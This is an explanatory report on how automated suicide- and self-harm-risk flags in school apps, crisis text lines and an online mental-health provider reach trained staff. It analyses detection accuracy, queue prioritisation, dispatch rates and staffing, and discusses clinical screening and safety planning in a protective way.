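# Human escalation in automated mental-health triage: how risk flags reach trained staff in schools and on crisis lines, and what happens when no one is on duty

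## Automated risk flags and the people who receive them

Automated mental-health triage uses software to flag, or mark, messages, searches and chatbot conversations as possible signs of suicide, self-harm or other serious danger. Schools run such software on student accounts and in counseling apps, crisis lines run it on incoming texts, and some makers of consumer chatbots run it on their users' conversations. A flag can help the person who wrote the message only if someone acts on it. Escalation means passing the flag to a person with the authority and training to act, and services differ greatly in whether and how they do this.

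Brittani Phillips counsels middle schoolers at Interlachen Jr.-Sr. High School in Putnam County, Florida. At about seven one evening in the spring of 2025, she checked her phone and found a "severe" alert about an eighth grader. It came from Alongside, a chat app that her district provides and that students use outside school hours. According to EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It*, Phillips spent the evening on the phone with the boy's mother, trying to work out what was going on and how vulnerable he was. She also called the police. She tells students in advance that she can't always keep their chats confidential. The boy is alive, and by the next school year he was in ninth grade and made a point of greeting her in the hallway. Phillips believes the episode built trust with the family.

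This is one case, told by the counselor who handled it, and nobody can know what the boy would have done if she had not checked her phone. It is still useful because it shows every stage of an escalation.

### From flag to follow-up

The first stage is detection, in which software reads what someone typed and flags it. During review, a person called the reviewer reads the flagged content and decides whether it should go further. The next stage is contact, when a responder gets in touch with the individual at risk or someone near them. The responder then makes an assessment of how serious the danger is and how soon it might come. Follow-up covers the days and weeks afterward. Many services also name a designated contact in advance, such as a parent, a school counselor or a safeguarding lead, to hear about serious flags.

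Phillips was the designated contact, reviewer and responder. A larger service can split these roles, so that a reviewer on shift reads the flag and then calls the counselor. Giving all three roles to one person is cheaper and probably faster when that person is awake, but if they are asleep, review, contact and assessment all fail.

The most forceful step a responder can take is emergency dispatch, which means sending police or an ambulance to someone judged to be in immediate danger. The clearest written rules for it come from the 988 Lifeline, the US national suicide and crisis line, which people reach by call, text or chat. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* (2024) requires counselors to request dispatch, with or without the person's consent, when a person at imminent risk remains unwilling or unable to secure their own safety, or when an attempt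 is already under way. Before that point, counselors must use what 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026) calls the least invasive intervention. They try to agree on a plan for safety with the person, consider every other available resource, and use involuntary methods only as a last resort.

Dispatch is rare on the line. Crisis Now (2025), a US crisis-care initiative, pooled several sets of call data and counted 98,191 emergency rescues among about 5.26 million answered calls, or 1.87 percent. That count includes rescues the caller agreed to and cases where responders never found the person, so the share of callers who met police against their will is lower. The practice still has determined critics. US crisis lines have often called it "active rescue," a phrase the line's administrator dropped when it replaced its 2011 policy. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey,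 a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the new policy was functionally "not that different."

### Three designs

Services differ mostly in how many of these stages they give to a person. In staffed escalation, a trained person handles every serious flag and makes contact. In a notification-only design, software alerts the designated contact directly, and no one checks that they read the alert. In a referral-only design, software shows the user a hotline number or another resource and notifies no one.

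| Design | Who sees the flag | Whom the service contacts | What happens at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed escalation | A trained reviewer | A parent, the school or another designated contact; emergency services if the danger is immediate | Someone on shift reads the flag and starts calling, if the service staffs the night |
| Notification-only | The designated contact, if they look | The designated contact, by automatic message | The alert waits on a phone until its owner wakes up |
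| Referral-only | No one | No one | The user sees the same number as at noon, and calls it or doesn't |

Actual arrangements can span more than one row. Some schools send flags elsewhere so that they don't sit unread on a phone. Researchers writing in Time found that many schools automatically direct suicide-risk alerts to local law enforcement on weekends and holidays, when no staff are on hand to review them. The police may therefore get a flag before anyone has read it, whereas a 988 counselor talks to the person first and calls the police if talking fails.

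Knowing who bought an app isn't enough to tell how it handles risk. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a risk assessment by a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, sorts products into consumer apps, which people download for themselves, and institutional apps, which schools deploy. Consumer apps often have no people behind them, while institutional apps can, but a school can also buy an app with only limited alerts. Wysa, a mental health chatbot company, sells a youth version to schools and counseling services. Its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that, depending on the service purchased, the buyer can receive an alert if a user clicks through the app to call a crisis hotline. That alert depends on the click, so a student who looks at the number and closes the app doesn't trigger it.

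On the evening in Putnam County, Phillips received an alert, read it and acted. Her experience would have been much the same under staffed escalation or a notification-only design. The two designs differ only on nights when nobody reads the alert, so it is hard to tell from a success story which one a school has bought.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Sensitivity and positive predictive value measure how accurately the software flags crises. Sensitivity is the share of real crises that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that turn out to be real crises.

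In a hypothetical school of 1,000 students, ten are in crisis. The software flags 40 students, including eight of those ten. Its sensitivity is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent, and its positive predictive value is 8 out of 40, or 20 percent. It misses two students in crisis and wrongly flags 32 others.

Positive predictive value, the share of flagged students who are in crisis, depends on the school as much as on the software. In a school where only five students are in crisis, the same software with the same error rates catches four of them and flags about 32 others, so its positive predictive value drops to roughly 11 percent. Crises are rare in most populations, so false alarms usually outnumber real ones even when the software is fairly good. A looser threshold catches more of the missed students but adds more false alarms.

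The consequences of a false alarm depend on the system's design. If each flag takes a reviewer fifteen minutes, the forty flags in the example take ten hours, eight of them spent on students who were fine. With no reviewer, those 32 false alarms go straight to parents or the police. In a referral-only design, a false alarm does little more than show someone a hotline number they didn't need, so the maker can let the system flag freely.

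By February of the 2025–26 school year, Phillips had received 19 severe alerts from 393 active users, but some students had set off several, so the alerts came from fewer than 19 children. Some alerts came from middle schoolers, usually boys, who invented reports of abuse to find out whether anyone was listening. Phillips takes them aside and watches how their body language changes as they talk, which a program that only reads text can't do. She says fewer boys try it each year.

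A school that keeps records can work out the software's positive predictive value, because someone looked into each flag. Sensitivity is much harder to work out, because a crisis that the software missed produces no alert, and the school learns of it some other way or not at all.

### What a responder is supposed to find out and do

Software flags risk from words a person has already written, while a structured risk assessment uses direct questions. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or Columbia scale, is a widely used set of such questions that researchers at three US universities developed for a 2007 study of adolescents with depression. *Columbia Protocol* (2025), from the Center of Excellence for Behavioral Health in Nursing Facilities, lays out a short version with at most six questions. Everyone is first asked whether, in the past month, they have wished to be dead and whether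 they have had thoughts of killing themselves. Those who have had thoughts of killing themselves are then asked whether they have thought about how, had some intention of acting, and worked out a plan they meant to carry out. Finally, everyone is asked whether they have ever done anything, or prepared to do anything, to end their life, and if so, whether it was within the past three months.

Suicidal intention, a plan, or recent suicidal behavior counts as high risk and calls for immediate help, with someone staying with the person until a professional has evaluated them. Suicidal thoughts without intention call for a referral to behavioral health care. *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, a systematic review, describes the full scale as having 18 items in four parts: the severity of the thoughts, their intensity (frequency, duration, controllability, deterrents and reasons), past behavior,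 and the physical harm done by any attempt.

The Columbia Lighthouse Project, which promotes the scale, says in *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* that asking the questions requires no clinical training. Its *FAQ* tells organizations to write their own next steps and asks them not to treat moderate or low risk like high risk, since doing so wastes the staff time that screening is meant to save. Parents and teachers can answer when a child can't, which is close to what Phillips was after when she questioned the mother. The Project also addresses the common fear that asking about suicide plants the idea. It cites a 2005 study of high school students that found no such effect, and a review of 13 papers, none of which showed a statistically significant rise in suicidal thoughts.

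For someone who can safely stay at home, the usual next step is a safety plan. Foster, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, describe it as a brief, personal plan that a clinician, the young person and the family draw up together. The common Stanley-Brown form has six steps:

1. The warning signs that a crisis is coming.
2. Things the person can do alone to cope.
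3. People and places that offer distraction.
4. Trusted people to tell.
5. Professionals and agencies to contact.
6. Ways to make the surroundings safer.

A hotline number is one entry under step five. It is also all that a referral-only design is sure to deliver.

The evidence for safety plans is good in adults. Foster and colleagues cite a relative risk of 0.57 for suicidal behavior, meaning that people who got safety planning had 43 percent fewer attempts and deaths combined. A much-cited 2018 study of veterans found a drop of about 45 percent over six months. Foster and colleagues call that study a randomized trial, but *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, which proposes a way to rate apps' crisis features, correctly describes it as quasi-experimental, because patients were not randomly assigned to get the plan. Those who got the plan also received structured follow-up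 calls, so the result reflects the combined effect of both. The studies of young people are smaller and weaker. In one randomized trial of a family crisis intervention that included a safety plan, 92 percent of young patients went on to follow-up care, compared with 76 percent under usual care. This is encouraging, but the figures measure attendance at follow-up care rather than suicide attempts.

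### Why software entered at all

All of this takes staff time, and schools don't have much of it. The American School Counselor Association (ASCA, 2026) reports a national ratio of 371 students per counselor for 2024–25, the lowest since it began tracking in 1986 but still far above the 250 it recommends. The shortage is mostly in the lower grades. High schools now meet the recommendation, with estimates between 195 and 224 students per counselor, while estimates for elementary and middle schools are between 571 and 694. These grade-level figures come from the 35 states that report the two groups separately.

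Student-to-counselor ratios also vary widely by state. In ASCA's *Student-to-School-Counselor Ratio 2024–2025*, Vermont has 172 students per counselor, Florida 425 and Arizona 570. The same table lists 132,270 counselors for about 49.3 million students, and reaching 250 students per counselor everywhere would take roughly 65,000 more counselors. Current counselors don't spend all their time counseling. In a survey ASCA sent out in October 2025, 59 percent cited inappropriate duties as a source of strain.

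Phillips has around 360 middle schoolers. Alongside says its price starts at about $10 per student per year, so covering them would cost around $3,600, a small fraction of a counselor's salary. Phillips says the app deals with the "small fires," such as breakups, and leaves her time for students nearing a crisis. Sarah Caliboso-Soto, a clinical social worker at the University of Southern California, told EdSurge that such tools can serve as a first line of defense, but that schools should watch whether students end up seeing trained people less often. Software that finds more students in danger also makes more work for the same counselor.

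Everyone who contacts a crisis line has already asked for help, but the lines struggle with how many people do so at once. People have contacted 988 about 17.7 million times since its launch in July 2022, according to *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*. Of those contacts, 8.3 million came between June 2024 and July 2025, an average of roughly 900 an hour. When a local center is unavailable or the wait grows too long, the network redirects callers to national backup centers, as *The 988 suicide hotline* explains. Rerouting finds callers a free counselor, but it doesn't determine who should go first when more people are waiting than counselors can answer. Crisis Text Line, a separate US service that works by text message, uses software to make that choice.

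## How crisis lines use automated flags to order the queue

Many chat services run their queues the simplest way, answering people in the order they arrive, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023). This does little harm while the queue is short. Once messages outnumber counselors, someone in immediate danger can wait behind a dozen people who are distressed but not in danger.

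Suppose 20 people are waiting and a counselor becomes free every three minutes. The last person in line waits an hour. If software moves that person to the front, they wait three minutes and each of the other 19 waits three minutes longer, so the total waiting time stays the same. Reordering adds no counseling time, so it only helps if the software flags the right people and flags few of them. If it flags ten of the 20, the last of those ten still waits half an hour.

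Long queues are common because demand is concentrated at certain times. Text About It, a free Irish text line run by the youth organization spunout, handled about 135 conversations on an average day between 2020 and 2025 and 654 on its busiest, according to spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026). Over those five years it had 40,968 conversations in the two hours before midnight and 7,649 between 6 and 8 a.m. Crisis Text Line told Caring Magazine that its volume rose fourfold in the two days after a US election. The people in most danger also tend to write at night. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) reports that its largest influx of texters at imminent risk came between midnight and 4 a.m.

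Few helplines can afford to staff every hour at the level their busiest hour requires. Swaminathan and colleagues note that in 2020 the line that later became 988 responded to only about 30 percent of incoming chats. The Social Science Research Council, a US research nonprofit, describes many helplines as underfunded, understaffed and overwhelmed. It finds their interest in automated triage understandable but criticizes companies for marketing AI to them as a silver bullet.

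### From a list of words to a trained model

Crisis Text Line launched in 2013 with a list of 50 words that its staff chose mostly by instinct. If any of them appeared in a texter's first few messages, the software highlighted the conversation in orange and moved it to the top of the queue. It wrongly flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" because of one word, and it missed a texter who described being on the way to a dangerous place without using any word on the list.

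By 2017 the organization had replaced the list with a model that learned its own vocabulary. The developers used surveys that counselors fill in after each conversation to identify texters the counselors had judged high-risk. They measured how strongly each word or phrase in those texters' opening messages was associated with the high-risk label, using pointwise mutual information. For a phrase w and a label h, this is log[P(w,h) / (P(w) × P(h))]. The value is zero if the phrase appears in high-risk conversations as often as chance would predict, positive if it appears more often, and negative if it appears less often.

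The developers tested this model on more than 45,000 new conversations, and *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that it was 90.2 percent accurate. But about 3 percent of conversations involve imminent risk, according to Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), so if the test sample was similar, a program that flagged nobody would have been about 97 percent accurate. The comparison with the old word list is more useful: the new model gave 52 percent fewer false alarms and missed 13 percent fewer of the texters at imminent risk. Most of the gain was therefore in moving fewer people to the front of the queue who didn't need to be there.

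A later version used a group of deep neural networks, and Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that it identified 86 percent of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations. The organization gives an example from an evening in December 2017, when a viral Instagram post brought in a record number of texters. One texter wrote in their first message that they had already acted to end their life. The model moved the message to the top of the queue, a counselor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the texter safe within an hour. If counselors had answered in order of arrival, the texter could have waited most of that hour for a reply.

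Crisis Text Line also measured waiting times, and Swaminathan and colleagues cite its figures. The median wait for high-risk texters fell from 8 minutes to 3, and the 75th-percentile wait fell from 35 minutes to 11. The second drop probably matters more, because a quarter of high-risk texters had been waiting longer than 35 minutes. These are the organization's own numbers, and a change in volunteers or volume between the two periods could account for part of the improvement.

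### What happens to a high-risk texter now

Crisis Text Line still triages this way. In a December 2025 article in the magazine Interconnected, it described software that routes messages suggesting suicidal thoughts or self-harm to the top of the queue. Crisis Text Line sets out the rest of the process on its safety page:

1. The person texts the line and gets an automatic message asking about their crisis.
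2. An algorithm estimates the risk from what they write and moves high-risk texters ahead of the others.
3. A volunteer counselor joins and, while listening, asks questions to find out how serious the danger is.
4. If the danger looks imminent, the counselor and the texter work on a safety plan.
5. If the texter can't or won't stay safe, a clinical supervisor decides whether to call emergency services.

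In *Text Psychometrics*, which uses conversations from 2017 to 2022, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) describe counselors asking first about suicidal thoughts, then about a plan, then about access to the means, and finally about whether the person expects to act within 48 hours. Crisis Text Line's 2017 definition of imminent risk used 24 hours. The longer window brings more people to a supervisor's attention and makes figures from different years hard to compare.

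Crisis Text Line says high-risk texters reach a counselor in less than a minute on average. It aims to answer everyone else in under five minutes, though its *Frequently Asked Questions* warns of longer waits late at night. An average of less than a minute can still include a few long waits, and high-risk texters the model misses wait with everyone else.

A missed risk is less dangerous on a crisis line than in a school, because everyone who stays in the queue will reach a counselor, who can find the danger the model overlooked. When software that scans student accounts misses a message, there may be no second chance, because nobody was going to read it. A false alarm also does little harm on a crisis line, since it moves someone up the queue and doesn't send the police. Crisis Text Line can therefore use a fairly crude model in step two, provided that people take over from step three onward.

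Crisis Text Line's *2025 National Mental Health Insights* (2026) reports 1,500,432 conversations in 2025, or about 4,100 a day. The organization's *Annual Trends* (2026) reports that volunteers gave over 700,000 hours, or about 28 minutes per conversation. Dena Trujillo, its chief executive, says in Edwards's *Complete Interview with Dena Trujillo* that one clinician oversees 20 volunteers. If each volunteer handles about two conversations an hour and 3 percent of conversations involve imminent risk, the clinician can expect an imminent-risk conversation roughly every 50 minutes. That is manageable on average, but on a bad night two or three could arrive together while the clinician still has at least 17 other volunteers to watch.

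### How often it ends in a dispatch

In its 2023 report, Crisis Text Line said that about 20 percent of conversations involved some suicidal thoughts and 3 percent involved imminent risk. Of the texters at imminent risk, 69 percent calmed down enough during the conversation to need no emergency services. By these figures, about 30 in every 1,000 conversations involved imminent risk, and about nine led to a dispatch request. The figures in Crisis Text Line (2020) were much lower, with about ten in 1,000 conversations reaching the highest risk level and four of those ending in a rescue.

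The 2025 data contain 4,575 emergency interventions, or about three per 1,000 conversations. The true rate is somewhat higher, because the intervention count covers only the line's main text number, while the conversation total covers every channel. The main number had 725,971 texters, which gives a rate of about six interventions per 1,000 texters. Texas Public Radio (2017) reported about 20 active rescues a day, compared with 12 to 13 a day in 2025, when more people wrote in than ever before. Dispatch has therefore become rarer on this line, but it's unclear how much of the fall is because more conversations end calmly and how much is because supervisors have changed what they treat as imminent risk.

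Other services send help more often. Text About It coordinated 2,922 emergency interventions over its 250,000 conversations, about 12 per 1,000, and the rate in the 988 call data described earlier was about 19 per 1,000. The services count different things and hear from different people, so the difference in rates isn't evidence that one is too quick to send help or another too slow.

Crisis Text Line can't locate a texter, so the supervisor calls a local 911 center and gives it the texter's phone number and carrier. The center follows its own procedures for finding the person while the volunteer keeps texting with them. The supervisor explains that this is a mental health crisis, but local services decide whether to send an ambulance, the fire department, police with mental health training or, in some communities, a mobile crisis team. Crisis Text Line acknowledges that involving police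 can be a risk, particularly for people of color.

Written rules for this decision are fairly recent. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) cites a 2007 evaluation of eight US crisis centers in which emergency responses varied considerably. The centers started a rescue in only 37.9 percent of cases where callers had taken some action to kill themselves just before calling. Findings like this one led the national line to write an explicit policy. Those callers had already reached a counselor, so a better queue would not have helped them.

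### Crisis Message Detector 1

The fullest public account of a triage system in live use comes from Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online, rather than from a crisis line. Cerebral's patients can message their care teams about appointments, medication or anything else, and some write during a crisis. Swaminathan and colleagues built Crisis Message Detector 1 to find those messages and show them to the company's crisis specialists. It screens for suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence and self-injury.

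A script runs every ten minutes and collects the messages that patients have sent since the last run. A filter first checks each message for 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts." Messages that contain none of them are not analyzed further. The filter is deliberately crude because fewer than 1 percent of messages concern a crisis, and it can rule out most of the rest with little computation.

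Messages that pass go to a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The software scores each phrase of up to five words in the message, giving higher scores to phrases that are rare in other messages. The regression multiplies each score by a weight learned in training, adds the results to get a number z, and converts z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The developers then had to choose how high p must be before the system raises a flag. They asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would be willing to read to avoid missing one real crisis, and the agreed answer after discussion was 20. If the model's probabilities are accurate, flagging makes sense whenever 20 × p exceeds 1 − p, which means whenever p is above 1/21, or about 0.048. The team also searched for the cutoff that gave the lowest total of errors, counting each missed crisis as 20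 false alarms, and got a lower value of 0.01. The system therefore flags a message if it estimates at least a 1 percent chance of a crisis.

Each flag appears as a post in a Slack channel, with the text of the message, the time, and a link to the patient's chart. A crisis specialist reads it and presses one of two buttons, "appropriately flagged" or "inappropriately flagged." A database stores the answer, which the developers can use to retrain the model. No one contacts a patient about a flag until a specialist has reviewed it. Ordinary support staff still read the unflagged messages, and company policy requires them to pass any crisis to the specialists.

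In October 2022 the system processed 102,471 messages from 32,803 patients. The filter passed 9,795 of the messages, and 529 of those were real crises. Swaminathan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.975 and a positive predictive value of 0.66, meaning that about two in three flagged messages were real crises. Daily sensitivity fell as low as 0.89, and daily positive predictive value as low as 0.48.

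The same kind of model had done much worse on older messages. In a test on 481 of them, it caught 99 percent of the crises but also flagged 88 percent of the messages that weren't crises. Its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.98 in live use. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen crisis message above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) The developers say many of the older non-crisis messages came from patients in the week before a crisis, which made them unusually hard to tell apart from crisis messages. That's plausible, and it means the 0.98 is partly due to live use including messages that are easy to recognize as ordinary, such as those about rescheduling an appointment.

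### How many crises did it miss?

The paper gives two different figures for the number of crises the filter stopped, and the headline sensitivity depends on that number. One table lists 28 among the 92,676 messages that the filter stopped. The error analysis counts only four, out of 17 missed crises in total. The filter stopped those four because they used phrases, such as "tired of being alive", that weren't on its list.

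With 13 misses by the regression, the system caught 516 of the 529 crises that passed the filter, which matches the reported sensitivity of 0.975. That figure therefore excludes any crises the filter stopped. If the filter stopped four, the whole system's sensitivity falls to 516 out of 533, or 97 percent. If it stopped 28, sensitivity falls to 516 out of 557, or 93 percent. The paper's other numbers don't show which count is right, since the filter's reported performance fits four and the reported share of crises among all messages fits 28 better.

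Both versions probably overstate the software's accuracy. The developers counted a miss only if support staff later noticed the message and a specialist entered it in a spreadsheet. They assumed every other unflagged message was harmless, so a crisis that both the software and the staff overlooked counted as a correct result.

### Nine hours to ten minutes

In October 2022, the reported daily median time from a patient sending a crisis message to a specialist triaging it was between 8 and 13 minutes. Before the system went live, response times averaged more than nine hours, according to an internal analysis.

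Nearly all of the remaining delay came from the software. Messages took a median of 8 to 11 minutes to appear in Slack, largely because the script ran only every ten minutes. Running it more often would be an easy improvement. Once a message appeared, specialists dealt with it within about a minute, which was possible only because someone was watching the channel.

The comparison is weak. It compares an average with a median, and a few messages left over a weekend can raise an average considerably. The nine-hour figure is for responses to chat messages, while the later figure measures the time until a specialist presses a button, which may be before anyone has reached the patient. There was no control group, so other changes at the company could have contributed. Cerebral is also among the authors' affiliations. Even so, it's hard to see how these problems could fully explain a change from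 hours to minutes. The faster responses don't show that patients came to less harm, and Swaminathan and colleagues leave hospital admissions and emergency visits to future work.

The study also defines a "real crisis" broadly, as any message that deserved a specialist's attention, including ambiguous ones such as "I need help." Only some of the 529 would have met Crisis Text Line's definition of imminent risk. The patients were adults, so a school can't assume that the model would do as well with 13-year-olds. Results were about the same for patients aged 18 to 21, the youngest Cerebral treats, but that group had only about 40 crises, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 87 percent.

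### What the numbers mean for a review team

If 516 correct flags made up 66 percent of the total, the system raised about 780 flags that month, including about 265 false alarms. That is about 25 flags a day. Without the software, someone would have had to read about 3,300 messages a day to find those crises. At fifteen minutes per flag, the time assumed in the earlier school example, reviewing 25 flags takes a little over six hours. One person could do that in a shift if all the flags arrived during it.

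Here too, positive predictive value falls as crises become rarer. The size of the drop can be calculated from the sensitivity s, the false alarm rate f, and the share r of messages that are real crises.

Positive predictive value = (s × r) / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

At Cerebral, 5.4 percent of the messages that passed the filter were crises. The software caught 97.5 percent of those and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other filtered messages. If crises were ten times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, about 53 of 9,795 filtered messages would be crises. The software would catch 52 of them and wrongly flag about 290 other messages. The team would get about 340 flags a month, and only 15 percent of them would be real crises.

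| | At Cerebral | Crises ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered messages per month | 9,795 | 9,795 |
| Real crises among them | 529 | 53 |
| Flags per month | about 780 | about 340 |
| Flags that are real | about 515 | about 52 |
| Positive predictive value | 66% | 15% |
| Review time per real crisis, at 15 minutes a flag | 23 minutes | 1 hour 39 minutes |

When crises become rarer, the total workload falls, but a larger share of the flags are false. This is because the number of false alarms depends mostly on how many messages people send. A service with ten times Cerebral's traffic and the rarer crises would have the same 515 real flags to find each month, but among about 3,400 flags. Reviewing them all would take about 28 hours of staff time a day instead of six. Message volume and the false alarm rate are therefore a better basis for planning a team than the expected number of crises.

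Those 28 hours might still be worthwhile. At a positive predictive value of 15 percent, reviewers see five to six false alarms for every crisis caught, well below the 20 that Cerebral's staff said they would accept. Keeping reviewers attentive is the harder problem. Reading the next flag carefully takes more discipline after a morning when six out of seven were false alarms than when two out of three were real. A service that cuts reviewers because most flags have become false may miss the few real crises.

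Flags don't arrive evenly through the day. If Cerebral's flags followed the pattern at Text About It, where 44 percent of conversations took place between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., 11 of its average 25 a day would arrive in those six hours. The daily average is therefore a poor guide to how many staff a service needs at night.

### Telling immediate danger from general risk

A large share of people who text a crisis line mention suicide, and the counselor needs to know which of them may act tonight. Software is much worse at identifying them than at the fairly easy task of separating a suicidal message from one about a prescription.

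Sahar is an Israeli hotline that offers anonymous support by online chat, with about 400 trained volunteers. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,309 Sahar chats that involved suicide risk. In 312, the danger was imminent, meaning a high probability of an attempt within hours or days. The other 2,997 involved suicidal thoughts without that urgency. The researchers compiled lists of phrases for 38 psychological factors, counted how often each list matched a chat, and trained a logistic regression on the counts.

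The model had an AUC of 0.688, a sensitivity of 49.2 percent and a positive predictive value of 46.7 percent. At those rates, it would find about 154 of the 312 imminent cases, miss about 158 and wrongly flag about 175 that were not imminent. Levi-Belz and colleagues advise caution in interpreting results from a model this weak.

The model's errors make some sense given what it learned. A stated plan together with intent was the strongest sign of imminent danger, as it is on the Columbia scale, while talk of depression and emotional pain indicated general risk instead. A model that responded only to how much someone was suffering would therefore tend to put suicidal people at general risk ahead of those in imminent danger.

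At Sahar, a volunteer who thinks the danger is imminent consults an on-call supervisor, a licensed mental health professional, during the chat. The two decide together, rather than leaving it to software, whether to escalate, which means involving the police or the country's online child protection bureau immediately. The volunteer has been talking to the person, for 37 minutes in an average chat, and the supervisor has the training and some distance from the conversation. At Crisis Text Line, the volunteer raises the concern and the supervisor decides. Both arrangements protect the texter if a tired volunteer overreacts or hesitates, but only when a supervisor is available.

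The study counted a chat as imminent if two people had jointly decided to escalate it, so the model learned to predict their judgment. Nobody checked that judgment against what the callers later did. Three clinical psychologists reread 600 chats without seeing the volunteers' labels, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the volunteers' (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the psychologists and volunteers could share the same blind spots.

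Low and colleagues tested whether a model could use Crisis Text Line conversations to predict an emergency intervention before it happened. Their test set had 206 conversations that ended in an emergency intervention and 2,152 in which the texter had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or time frame. The model did almost as well with the first three-quarters of a conversation as with all of it, and it had some predictive power after 28 messages, so in principle it could alert a supervisor early.

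That result overstates how well the model would work in practice, for two reasons. First, the researchers left out texters at intermediate risk, such as those with a plan but no time frame, who are the hardest for a supervisor to judge. Second, the strongest predictor was any mention of lethal means. Counselors normally ask about means only after they have heard about thoughts and a plan, so the model was probably detecting, in part, how far the counselor had already gotten in the risk assessment.

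### When the counselors' labels are wrong

Most of these models learn from labels that counselors assign at the end of a conversation, often while the next person is waiting. These labels can be unreliable, as an older study of SafeUT shows. SafeUT is a crisis chat and tip line app staffed by licensed or license-eligible clinical social workers, and its users in the study were in Utah, Idaho and Nevada. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 5,992 SafeUT conversations from 2020 and 2021. Counselors had rated 85.3 percent of the conversations as lower risk, and 1.95 percent had led to an emergency referral, which could involve a mobile crisis team, a school, police or paramedics.

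The network flagged 62 percent of the higher-risk conversations, and 59.5 percent of its flags were correct. A simpler model based on word counts flagged 39.5 percent of those conversations, though a larger share of its flags were correct.

Four reviewers then read the 65 conversations in which the network and the counselor disagreed. The network had apparently missed 32 higher-risk conversations, but the reviewers thought 15 of these were lower risk. The other 33 were apparent false alarms. The reviewers considered 13 of those higher risk according to the paper's table, or about 20 according to its text, which contradicts the table. In total, they sided with the network in 28 of the 65 disagreements using the table's figure, or about 35 using the text's.

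Broadbent and colleagues suggest that the network had learned real signs of risk despite inconsistent labels. They also mention that the software may have done less well than the review indicated, because counselors could see a client's earlier conversations and may have known something the reviewers didn't. The reviewers read only the disagreements, so nobody knows how often the counselor and the network were both wrong. Before trusting a sensitivity figure for its own system, a service would need a second person to reread a random sample of conversations, including unflagged ones.

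| System | What it tries to separate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Message Detector 1 (Swaminathan and colleagues) | Messages that need a crisis specialist from all others | 97.5% | 66% | Live messages |
| SafeUT model (Broadbent and colleagues) | Moderate or higher risk from lower risk | 62% | 59.5% | Past conversations |
| Sahar model (Levi-Belz and colleagues) | Imminent risk from other suicide risk | 49.2% | 46.7% | Past chats |

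The models differ in quality and the services have different users, so the table isn't a ranking. Still, performance gets worse as the distinction gets finer, as one would expect if people use many of the same words to describe suicidal thoughts as they do when they are about to act.

### Newer language models

The systems above mostly use methods that predate large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and handle context far better than word lists do. Research on using these models in helplines is growing, but most of it tests them on old conversations. *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, a plan published in August 2026 for a review of the field, suggests that researchers are still working out which crisis lines use which AI tools.

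*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, 2025) used 1,348 sessions from Krisenchat, a German chat service for young people, with users aged 14 to 25. Three trained raters used the Columbia scale to sort each session into one of three groups: no suicidal thoughts, general suicidal thoughts, and a more advanced stage involving a method, intent or an attempt. A classifier built on a pretrained language model put 79 percent of test sessions in the right group, compared with 61 percent for an older type of model. The pretrained model was better at recognizing sessions without suicidal thoughts (AUC 0.96) than those with general thoughts (0.85) or at the advanced stage (0.87).

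These figures don't show how many false alarms the classifier would raise in a real queue, because real users don't fall into three equal groups. Thomas balanced the groups in the test data by duplicating sessions from the rarer ones.

Low and colleagues compared several kinds of model at identifying what Crisis Text Line conversations were about, from bullying to suicide. Gemma 7B, a small language model run on their own computers without extra training, averaged an AUC of 0.82. A purpose-built list of suicide-related phrases, combined with a regression trained on 4,000 conversations, reached 0.86. To avoid passing sensitive data to another company, they tested larger commercial models on public Reddit posts instead. There, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.91 and the phrase list 0.93. Both commercial models were several generations old when the study appeared in November 2026, so current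 ones may well do better.

The study also tested whether models recognize the phrases that clinicians unanimously consider typical of a problem. One simple method had a respectable average AUC of 0.82 on Crisis Text Line data but recognized only about half of those phrases. A service that chooses a triage tool by one summary figure could therefore buy one that misses plain statements of a problem. A service can check for this in an afternoon with a list of such phrases.

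Language models can also fail in a new way. In about 3 percent of cases, they returned an answer that the researchers' program couldn't read, and the researchers substituted a random score. That is tolerable in an experiment, but on a line with Crisis Text Line's traffic, about 120 people a day would be placed in the queue at random unless the service had decided in advance to have a person read those messages first.

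## How school device monitoring sends alerts to staff

School monitoring software scans what students write on their accounts, usually to a friend, a teacher or a search engine, whereas people who text a crisis line expect someone to read their messages. In a survey cited in *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity*, nearly 90 percent of US teachers said their school tracked students' activity on school or personal devices in 2021–22. The figure covers every kind of tracking, including teachers watching screens during class, so the share whose schools look for signs of suicide is smaller.

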